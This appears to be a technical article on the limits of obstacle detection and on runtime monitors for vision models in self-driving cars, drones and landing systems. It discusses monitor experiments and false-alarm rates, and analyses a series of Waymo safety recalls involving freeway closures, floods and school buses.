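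Shape also doesn't show whether an object is harmless. A plastic bag or a cloud of steam from a manhole can reflect enough laser light to look like a solid obstacle. An empty carton has the same outline as a crate of tools. Radar usually gets a weak reflection from thin plastic, but according to the survey of level crossings, it can also miss a child, so a missing radar reflection isn't a safe reason to drive on.

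Traffic rules depend on what an object is. A row of cones closes a lane, while a single fallen cone is debris to drive around. In one scene in *FOMO-3D*, the lidar-only detector labelled an emergency vehicle as a car. Even if the detected position and size were accurate, the planner would lack the information it needs to give way.

The argument that detecting an obstacle is enough, without identifying it, works best for trains and slow machines. A train can't steer, so braking is almost its only response, and a slow forklift can stop. A car may have to choose between braking hard in front of a lorry, swerving into the next lane and driving over the object, and the safest choice can depend on what the object is. The rail study's test obstacles are cubes between 50 cm and 3 metres wide, so its claim is limited in practice even for trains.

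### Water, holes and cables

Some hazards lie below the road surface. For holes in the middle of the driving area, the method of Ming and colleagues had an F1 score of 0.345, about half its score for raised obstacles. Fitting a single plane to the road scored 0.048.

Lidar has trouble detecting holes because its beams meet the road at a shallow angle. Suppose the sensor is 2 metres above the road and a hole 50 cm long begins 20 metres ahead. The beam that just clears the near edge drops only about 5 cm before it hits the far wall, so the lidar can't detect anything deeper, even if the hole goes down a metre. At 40 metres the drop is 2.5 cm, which is below the 5 cm threshold.

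Standing water can look like a flat road or reflect the laser away from the sensor, which leaves a gap in the data. Neither result shows how deep the water is. Flooded roads led to one of Waymo's recalls.

Methods for removing false alarms can make flat hazards harder to detect. Schmarje and colleagues use stereo depth to discard detections that don't rise from the road, such as shadows and painted markings. This cut Grounding DINO's false-positive rate on Fishyscapes by 39% without reducing its recall of raised objects. The same filter would probably discard a correctly detected oil spill.

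A flat hazard has to be recognised by its appearance, so the detector again needs training or a good prompt. Runwal and colleagues tested their vision-language model on photographs of roads, most of them cracked or potholed. It flagged 47% of the damaged roads and 38% of the undamaged ones. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was 82.8%, which they count as meeting their 80% goal. But 79% of the photographs showed damage, so flagging every photograph would have achieved almost the same precision. On video, the precision was 37.8%.

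A hanging cable poses a different problem, because the road beneath it is clear. At 30 metres, the beams of a 0.1-degree lidar are about 5 cm apart, so a horizontal cable 1 cm thick can lie between two of them. The cable would fill about 0.05% of a 40 cm voxel. Software also has to ignore bridges and high branches. If it does so by discarding everything above bonnet height, it will also discard a cable at windscreen height.

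### Why this transfers poorly to medical images

A road surface should be empty, so anything standing on it is suspect. A body scan has no equivalent, because tissue fills the whole region and healthy organs differ in shape between patients. Even a perfect outline of a lump would not settle whether it is a harmless cyst or a cancer, and the two need different treatment. Software that marks unusual areas may help a radiologist decide where to look first, but someone still has to name the condition.

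Text prompts are not currently enough to detect objects in specialised images. In *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2025), the open-vocabulary detectors Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT had average F1 scores of 0.04 and 0.03 when they had to find cells from text alone. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.06. The cells were visible, but microscope images differ greatly from the everyday photographs the detectors had trained on.

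## Runtime monitors and the cost of false alarms

In many designs, a runtime monitor, a component that checks a model during operation, uses the novelty score to reject inputs or outputs that seem unsafe. Each rejection briefly leaves the car or aircraft without an answer from that model, so a monitor can fail by discarding a correct answer as well as by accepting an error.

### Three kinds of monitor

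Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the information they use.

An ODD monitor checks whether the system is within its stated operating conditions, usually with sensors other than the camera. It may take position from satellite navigation, tilt from a motion sensor and rain from a weather report. Most ODD monitors are short lists of rules, such as "altitude between 20 and 50 metres", so engineers can verify them much like ordinary software.

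An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data before the vision model processes it. A simple monitor checks whether the image's brightness is within the training range. A more complex one may use a second network that learns to reconstruct training images and reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly.

A model-scope monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong about a given input. The signs may be low confidence, unusual internal features, disagreement between several copies of the network, or an object that vanishes for one video frame. Most papers call the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores OOD scores, but Dario and colleagues classify them as model-scope monitoring. Their reason is that an odd value inside a network can come from a strange image or from a misreading of an ordinary one, and the monitor's output doesn't distinguish between these causes.

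| | Unseen class | Widened scope | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Misses it if all the stated conditions hold | Detects a change in a listed condition, such as place, but not in an unlisted one, such as car size | Detects it only if another sensor measures the cause, such as rain |
| OOD monitor | Simple image statistics rarely detect it; methods that interpret the content sometimes do | Often detects it if the images look different | Often detects it |
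| Model-scope monitor | Detects it if the object causes low confidence or unusual features | Detects the resulting errors if they leave such signs | Sometimes detects it, but the damage can also upset the monitor |

A model can fail on an image that meets every stated condition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a model-scope monitor for such cases. Their network locates the corners of a runway that may be less than ten pixels wide in the image. An error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

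One monitor, for a network that analyses runway images, uses 512 recurring patterns found in the network's internal features. A pattern counted as "content" if it behaved the same way across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and as "style" if it depended on the source. Content patterns tend to follow runway edges and markings, while style patterns follow features such as haze and colour. The monitor checks which patterns are active and rejects the network's answer if the network has found too little of the runway. It needed only 34 of the 512 patterns, 78% of them content, and had an AUROC of 0.96. The test set was artificial, so the result is only an early sign that the method might catch real failures.

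### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor is meant to stop wrong answers, so researchers should measure how many it stops. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a substitute for that goal, and researchers with labelled test images do not need one because they can check which of the model's answers are wrong.

To find out how good a substitute it is, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which used the true labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones, which made 54 test cases with two networks. Some unfamiliar sets contained new classes, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and others contained adversarial attacks, images altered on purpose to cause errors.

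In the 18 cases with new classes, the perfect detector stopped a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The rest were errors on familiar images. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The 93% figure depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If a test contains equal numbers of both, a perfect detector of new classes stops 1/1.07, or about 93%, of the errors. If only one image in 100 shows a new class, the same detector stops about 13%. These percentages count all errors equally, regardless of harm, but the rare new object may be the one that the car hits.

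Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and their ranking changed with the measure. For example, the Outside-the-Box monitor was clearly the most cautious at stopping errors but didn't stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who relied on published OOD results could choose the wrong monitor.

They suggest a small improvement for monitors that learn from the training images what normal features look like. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these often had unusual features. Leaving misclassified images out when fitting Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors it stopped from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

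There is still a good case for flagging unfamiliar inputs. When an object belongs to a new class, every rejection is correct, because the model cannot give the right answer. In new conditions the model may well be right, but the developers have no test results to show it. Dario and colleagues call rejecting such inputs a precautionary principle. A monitor that uses the model's own features may fail under the same conditions as the model, whereas a separate check on the image or the weather is less likely to.

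The two positions are compatible if developers include unfamiliar inputs in the test and count the errors the monitor misses. Guérin and colleagues recommend this, but say that studies of error detection rarely do it.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on a small YOLO detector that locates the runway during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there.

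The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and tilt with a permitted approach cone, which extended from about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres from the runway and covered descent angles between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are), and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor rejected detections if the network's output values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

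The study uses three metrics, each a share of all test images:

$$SG = \Pr[\text{wrong and rejected}], \quad RH = \Pr[\text{wrong and accepted}], \quad AC = \Pr[\text{right and rejected}].$$

In the table below, $SG$ is the safety gain, $RH$ the residual hazard and $AC$ the availability cost. The last column gives the error rate on the images that the monitors accepted, calculated as $RH/(1-SG-AC)$.

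| Monitors | Errors stopped (SG) | Errors left (RH) | Correct answers rejected (AC) | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD (image statistics) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

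Together the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images. This stopped almost half of the errors, but it also meant rejecting images that the detector had been right about, which were 31.1% of all images. Rejecting as many images at random would have left errors on 12.0% of all images, compared with 10.5% with the monitors. The detector was therefore only slightly more likely to be right about an accepted image than it was about images in general without the monitors.

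Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement one another, because their combined safety gain was close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the gains would also nearly add up if the monitors rejected different images at random. Only the model-scope monitor's alarms were much better than chance. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for image statistics. But an ODD monitor also enforces the limits within which the makers have evidence, so it should reject even correct answers outside those limits.

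The second test used five kinds of corruption at three strengths. It left out the ODD monitor, which can't detect damage to the image because the recorded position stays the same.

| Corruption | Errors with no monitor | Errors left by image statistics | Correct answers rejected by image statistics | Errors left by model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strongest | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |
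| Noise, mildest | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% |
| Brightness, strongest | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 40.1% |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |

Under the strongest noise, the image-statistics monitor stopped every error by rejecting every image, which has the same effect as switching the detector off. That is sensible when the detector is wrong four times out of five. But the monitor also rejected nearly every image under the mildest noise, when the detector was still correct on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues consider such losses acceptable because these corruptions are rare, but that argument wouldn't hold for fog at an airport where fog is common.

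Medium frosted-glass blur, by contrast, nearly doubled the error rate, but the image-statistics monitor rejected only 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same share as of the undamaged ones. The blur evidently harmed the detector without pushing any of the four measurements far outside its usual range.

The model-scope monitor stopped only about 6% of the errors under the strongest noise. This may be because it checks the values attached to detected boxes, so it has nothing to check when the detector misses a runway.

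The study used synthetic images with only one object class, included no unseen objects, and tested very simple monitors. The ODD monitor had exact positions, which real instruments don't provide, and no weather data, although the written ODD requires clear daylight. Better monitors may do much better, but Dario and colleagues say availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

### Recognising Indian roads

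More elaborate methods can detect a new place very well. Schmidt and colleagues trained segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, and tested whether several scores could be used to distinguish other driving datasets from it.

Two of the scores measured feature density. Each was calculated by averaging the network's internal features over the whole image and finding how common that average was among the training images. The other two scores came from U3HS and Prior2Former, networks built to find unknown objects. These networks give an uncertainty for every pixel, which Schmidt and colleagues averaged into one score per image.

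| Score | AUROC, Indian roads | German images wrongly flagged when 95% of Indian ones are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Feature density, Gaussian mixture | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Feature density, nearest neighbour | 99.8% | 0.9% |
| Prior2Former, average uncertainty | 70.2% | 94.0% |
| U3HS, average uncertainty | 9.5% | 99.7% |

An AUROC of 9.5% means that U3HS was usually more uncertain about the German images than about the Indian ones. Both networks respond to small, distinct regions that don't fit the known classes, and averaging over a whole image hides much of this signal. A company therefore shouldn't expect an unknown-object detector to warn it that a car is outside its intended country, although the comparison doesn't show that the networks are bad at finding individual unknown objects, such as a llama.

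Satellite navigation can also distinguish driving in India from driving in Germany, and more simply. A feature-density score is more useful for detecting differences that no other instrument measures, but it doesn't show whether those differences affect the network's performance. The Gaussian-mixture score flagged A2D2, a dataset that Audi recorded in Germany, as strongly as the Indian roads, with an AUROC of 99.9%, even though Schmidt and colleagues treat A2D2 as a minor shift. Some of the difference may come from the cameras. A monitor using this score could reject almost every image after a change of camera, whether or not the network still worked.

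The score matched the harm better in simulated fog. Its AUROC rose from 68% in light fog to 98% in thick fog, while Prior2Former's segmentation score fell from 75.8% to 68.5%. Light fog was hard to detect but also did less damage. These results suggest a pattern, but three fog levels are too few to establish it.

Fog can also make object alarms less reliable. At a threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels, U3HS wrongly flagged 26% of familiar pixels in clear images and 45% in light fog. Prior2Former's rate stayed at about 16%, so the problem depends on the network.

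### A flight test of an ODD monitor

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested an ODD monitor in flight, using a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi. The drone's camera had to detect people, represented by mannequins, on a landing pad.

The detector's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a mapped area. The monitor calculated height above the ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the drone's altitude, as measured by satellite positioning. The drone made 12 flights, some deliberately outside these limits, such as at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

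The team labelled a random sample of 587 of the 6,993 images from the flights. Across all the labelled images, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the ODD, these figures were 87% and 96%.

These gains are much larger than in the runway experiment, probably because some flights went far outside the limits, where the mannequins were much harder to recognise. A fleet that rarely left its ODD would gain less. Even within the ODD, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins, and an ODD monitor cannot catch those misses. The two figures don't show how many correct detections the filter discarded.

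On the last flight, the team put three layers of clear tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the amount of edges fell to at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the flights within the ODD, so a simple threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly. The monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot, so the test doesn't show how the drone would have flown after an alarm.

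### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

The ODD sets position limits, but someone has to choose the threshold for a novelty score. A high AUROC shows only that a good threshold exists. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing that threshold across 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor, with nine kinds of threat.

They first chose the threshold with the best F1 score on a tuning set. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every test image. This can happen when most of the tuning images are errors. If 90% are, rejecting everything gives a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95. Dang and colleagues therefore also tried the geometric mean,

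$$g = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}},$$

where recall is the share of errors rejected and specificity is the share of correct answers accepted. Rejecting everything makes specificity zero, so $g$ is zero too.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning set included examples of the threat being tested. Developers rarely have such examples for an unforeseen threat, and if they did, they would normally use them to train the model. Published results that assume knowledge of the threat may therefore overstate how well monitors work in practice. Adding a mixture of other threats to the tuning set didn't reliably help. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar images alone, using the geometric mean.

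### From alarms per frame to alarms per hour

Many papers set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, so the other 5% trigger false alarms. The DLR detector processed up to 15 frames a second, or 54,000 an hour. At that rate, 5% would be 2,700 false alarms an hour.

Suppose a car meets an unseen object once every ten hours, the object is in view for three seconds, and the monitor flags 95% of the frames showing it. The monitor then raises about 43 correct alarms in ten hours, or 4.3 an hour.

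| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,700 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 540 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 54 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 5.4 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 0.54 | 89% |

The table's figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that the monitor catches 95% of the relevant frames at every threshold. In practice, a threshold strict enough to remove false alarms also makes the monitor miss more unseen objects.

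Developers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, five in a row at a 5% rate would occur only about once in 59 hours. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so an odd shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next. If each false alarm lasted two seconds, the 2,700 flagged frames would form 90 episodes an hour, and the five-frame rule would remove none of them. The rule would also delay every correct alarm by about a quarter of a second, or 7 metres at 100 km/h.

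The same 5% rate is much less of a problem in a clinic. A hospital that takes 200 scans a day would get about ten false alarms, and a radiologist could read those scans without the software.

A monitor's rate of missed errors can be compared with the International Electrotechnical Commission limits that Goldman and Tsotsos cite for safety parts that operate only occasionally. The loosest category allows one failure in 10 uses, and the strictest allows one in 10,000. The three runway monitors together missed 52% of the detector's errors, far more than even the loosest category permits. The comparison is rough, because one bad frame need not cause an accident and a monitor that checks every frame operates constantly rather than occasionally.

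### What happens after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the machine has something safer to do. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is correct, $h$ the average harm that a response prevents when it is, and $c$ the average harm that the response itself causes. The response reduces expected harm only if

$$p\,h > c.$$

If 7% of alarms are correct, as at the 0.1% rate in the table, a correct alarm must prevent about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm causes for the benefits to offset the harm.

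Slowing down often meets this condition because it does little harm. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h but only 14 metres from 50 km/h. Slowing down also gives the camera more time to get a better view. But a car that slows sharply 54 times an hour would be a hazard to the traffic behind it, and its passengers would soon stop using it.

Stopping is safest where nothing is likely to hit the vehicle, such as in a car park. On a motorway, a driver travelling at 120 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 129 metres to stop. If a bend hides a stopped car until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver will hit it unless they swerve. Stopping on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance is also dangerous. The car may therefore have to keep driving to a safe place, using either the vision system that has just triggered the alarm or a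 simpler backup.

Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready, which the safety driver in Tempe was not. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second while the driver looks up and works out what is wrong. Frequent false alarms make this worse because people learn to ignore the warnings. The DLR design includes a warning light and a count of the images outside the ODD in the last 30 seconds, to give the pilot more context. Torens and colleagues also suggest several warning levels before the aircraft leaves its ODD, so that the pilot has time to prepare.

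An air taxi that falsely detects a person on its landing pad can't simply stop, but it could hover and look again, fly to another pad or ask a pilot for help. Torens and colleagues don't regard such a false alarm as immediately unsafe, but they warn that it can become unsafe when these alternatives run out. Hovering uses battery power, and another pad may be occupied. Many false detections at once could block several landing sites, and an attacker might cause them deliberately.

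The designers also have to decide whether the vision system may resume after an alarm. If it resumes as soon as the score falls below the threshold, control may switch back and forth several times in a few seconds. If it stays off for the rest of the flight, even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 0.54 an hour, would disable it on about one in six 20-minute flights.

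## What Waymo's recalls show about new roads and unusual objects

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs thousands of driverless cars on American roads. When it decides that they have a safety defect, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes it. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it carries out the recall (here the legal term, not the detection measure) by updating the software or changing where the cars may drive. The cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, so a failure may not come from the vision models alone.

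In a self-driving car, perception software works out what surrounds the car, prediction software estimates how those things will move, and planning software then chooses what the car does. A mistake in any of the three can lead to the same crash. An engineer with the recorded sensor data could tell them apart by replaying the scene in simulation with a corrected description of the surroundings. If the simulated car still made the same mistake, perception wasn't the only problem. Waymo's filings include no such replays, so outsiders have to infer from the filings' wording which software failed.

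| Filed | Vehicles | Hazard | Failure described |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Pickup truck towed at an angle | Wrong prediction of its motion |
| June 2024 | 672 | Utility pole in an alley | Low "damage score" and a gap in the map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | Detection, or the response to it |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Moving off too early |
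| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads | Slowing without stopping |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Failure to recognise the zone, wrong priorities, or both |

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025). It had already driven millions of miles on freeways, and its tests in Phoenix dated from 2024. Its managers expected the difficulty to come from rare situations. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". An engineering director gave construction and police activity as examples, and both later caused trouble.

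The first incident listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) came five months after the launch. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones closing a lane and entered active roadworks.

Waymo's vehicles were already familiar with cones. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* gives Waymo's figure of more than 10,000 trips a day through construction zones, many of them presumably on ordinary streets. The freeway incidents therefore look like a case of widened scope, with known objects in a newer setting.

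Waymo reported that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, which suggests a perception failure. It said that in the Bay Area the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

A simple model shows how the two causes can combine. Let $p$ be the probability that the software gives to a lane being closed, $C$ the cost it assigns to entering a closed lane, and $B$ the cost of staying near some other hazard, such as a lorry drifting out of its lane. The car moves across if

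$$p\,C < B.$$

In an invented example, $B$ is 10, $p$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 15, so the product is 7.5 and the car enters the closed lane. The car would stay out if better perception raised $p$ to 0.9, making the product 13.5, or if $C$ were raised to 50 with no change in perception. Waymo's planner may work quite differently, but an engineer could reasonably attribute such an error to either $p$ or $C$.

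A closure is also harder to perceive than a cone. The gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car, and a detector that looks only for solid obstacles would correctly mark it as free space. The software has to join the cones into a line and treat the line as a barrier. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo has had trouble with details such as gaps between cones since it moved to software that learns driving from examples. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, he believes familiar things in unusual contexts confuse such a system. His explanation fits the incidents, but the filing doesn't confirm it.

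All thirteen entries took place on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the thirteen entries may have happened at only a few closures. That would make them weaker evidence about how often the software fails than thirteen separate errors. Shared software also means that one situation the developers missed can affect many cars within hours.

Waymo restricted freeway driving twice that spring. Its Field Safety Committee imposed the first limits during meetings that began on 20 April, and kept them until the company had improved how it handled freeway closures. It imposed the second on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported that freeway rides stopped in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

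The software update began on 16 June and reached every driverless car by 29 June. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help, and they have more time to respond when the car is moving slowly.

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Bay Area riders were still waiting on 30 July. That day, in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) expected their freeway service to resume "in the coming days".

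The problem came back in the autumn. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to Waymo. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three of the cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November.

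Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets and filed another recall on 19 November, for about 4,500 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June update evidently did not fully fix the problem. It may have reduced the error rate, but there is no public data on how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after it.

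### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio during severe weather. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed".

A failure to detect the water therefore can't explain what happened. Perception may still have contributed, because a car can detect a wet surface without measuring the water's depth. The planner would presumably have stopped the car if it had received a depth estimate of one metre. If the software had only a rough estimate, the error was to keep driving without a better one.

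Slowing down is often a good response to an uncertain hazard, but it helps much less if the car then drives into the hazard. Waymo's defect description covers only "higher speed roadways". The filing gives no reason for this limit, but it may be the danger from traffic behind a stopped car.

It is also unclear whether floods were new to the system. The *Los Angeles Times* report on the freeway suspension lists Texas, Tennessee and Georgia among the states where flash floods had forced Waymo to pause. The company was expanding quickly at the time, so its cars may have begun to encounter deep water more often, which could expose a weakness that had been in the software for years.

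### School buses and hand signals

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an Atlanta incident in which the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off.

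NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, a cause that has little to do with recognising the bus. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes concluded that the waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car on. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

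Unlike the freeway closures, the school bus incidents involved an ordinary street, bus and children, so a novelty score for the camera image would probably not have flagged the scene. The earlier software had not shown this behaviour, and Waymo's own update had made the software worse at a familiar task.

Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but school bus safety violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

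At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a car in Austin on 12 January 2026 that stopped for a bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. The software seems not to have identified the signals with confidence, so perception played some part, and referring the question to a person was a sensible precaution.

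A second recall from 19 November 2026 concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Most of the detail comes from the car site AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which agrees with a shorter account in *The Straits Times*. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. The software evidently recognised the signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of view. Uber's software in the Tempe crash similarly lost useful information when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. Waymo completed an update for the problem on 6 November.

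NHTSA is also investigating a collision near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and a Waymo car struck the child, causing minor injuries. Children are a known class, and the SUV may have hidden this child until late, so nothing published so far suggests that the input was unfamiliar.

### A towed truck, a pole and a chain

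On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision.

Both vehicles belonged to familiar classes, but the combination was unusual. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) identifies the defect as incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

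A vehicle's orientation is usually a good guide to its future position, because its wheels keep it moving roughly the way it points. Suppose a truck is travelling at 10 metres per second but sits 20 degrees off its path. A program that assumes the truck will move the way it points will place it 6.8 metres to one side of that path after two seconds. That is about two lane widths, so the lane ahead would seem clear. Waymo has not described its method in this detail, but an error of this kind would fit the facts, and it could have caused the collision even if the car detected the truck perfectly.

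Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare". It may well be rare among tow trucks, but a single badly towed truck led to two collisions. A fleet's risk from a rare object depends partly on how many of its cars encounter that object before someone intervenes.

The utility pole was a more ordinary object in an awkward place. On 21 May 2024, an empty car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

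- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface where cars could drive.
- The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was no other object nearby that the car would have avoided.

The damage score is evidently an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. Without one, a car would brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags. But a car can also detect a dangerous obstacle and still hit it if the software treats it as harmless. Because the perception software produced the score, the pole collision is best counted as a perception failure, even though the car may have located the pole correctly. Waymo updated both the software and the map.

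The barrier recall is the hardest to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the system's response. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more to the agency. None of the collisions caused an injury.

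A hanging chain may lie between two lidar beams, as a cable can, but a closed gate is large and solid, so a car that hits one is more likely to have misjudged it than to have failed to detect it. The filing doesn't give separate counts for chains and gates among the 16 collisions.

A company can also know that its cars have trouble with a type of object for some time before it has a fix. Waymo's cars had sixteen collisions with these barriers over two years. Waymo had identified the barriers as a weakness by the time NHTSA began asking about them in May 2024, but the final update did not reach the whole fleet until December. Even then, Waymo claimed to have greatly reduced such collisions, not eliminated them.

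### Narrowing the ODD as an interim remedy

An operator can respond quickly to a failure by shrinking the operational design domain (ODD) while its engineers work on the software. Waymo changed the flood limits on the day of the San Antonio incident, using weather-related controls and map changes, but the school-bus fix began to reach cars 44 days after the first known event.

A narrower ODD works best if the operator can easily tell when a car is outside it. That is easy with a ban on freeways, because every freeway is on the map, but a ban on flooded roads depends on forecasts and on knowing where water collects. About a month after Waymo tightened its weather limits, several of its cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta, and one had to be recovered, according to *FOX Business*. Waymo then paused service in the city. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded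 Roadway* (2026) still listed the permanent remedy as under development.

Freeway closures are even harder to handle. On 6 November 2026, Waymo changed its operating scope to reduce its cars' exposure to them, but three days later three more cars entered closed lanes. Waymo has not explained how this happened. Schedules of planned roadworks can be incomplete, and crews may close lanes at short notice after a crash.

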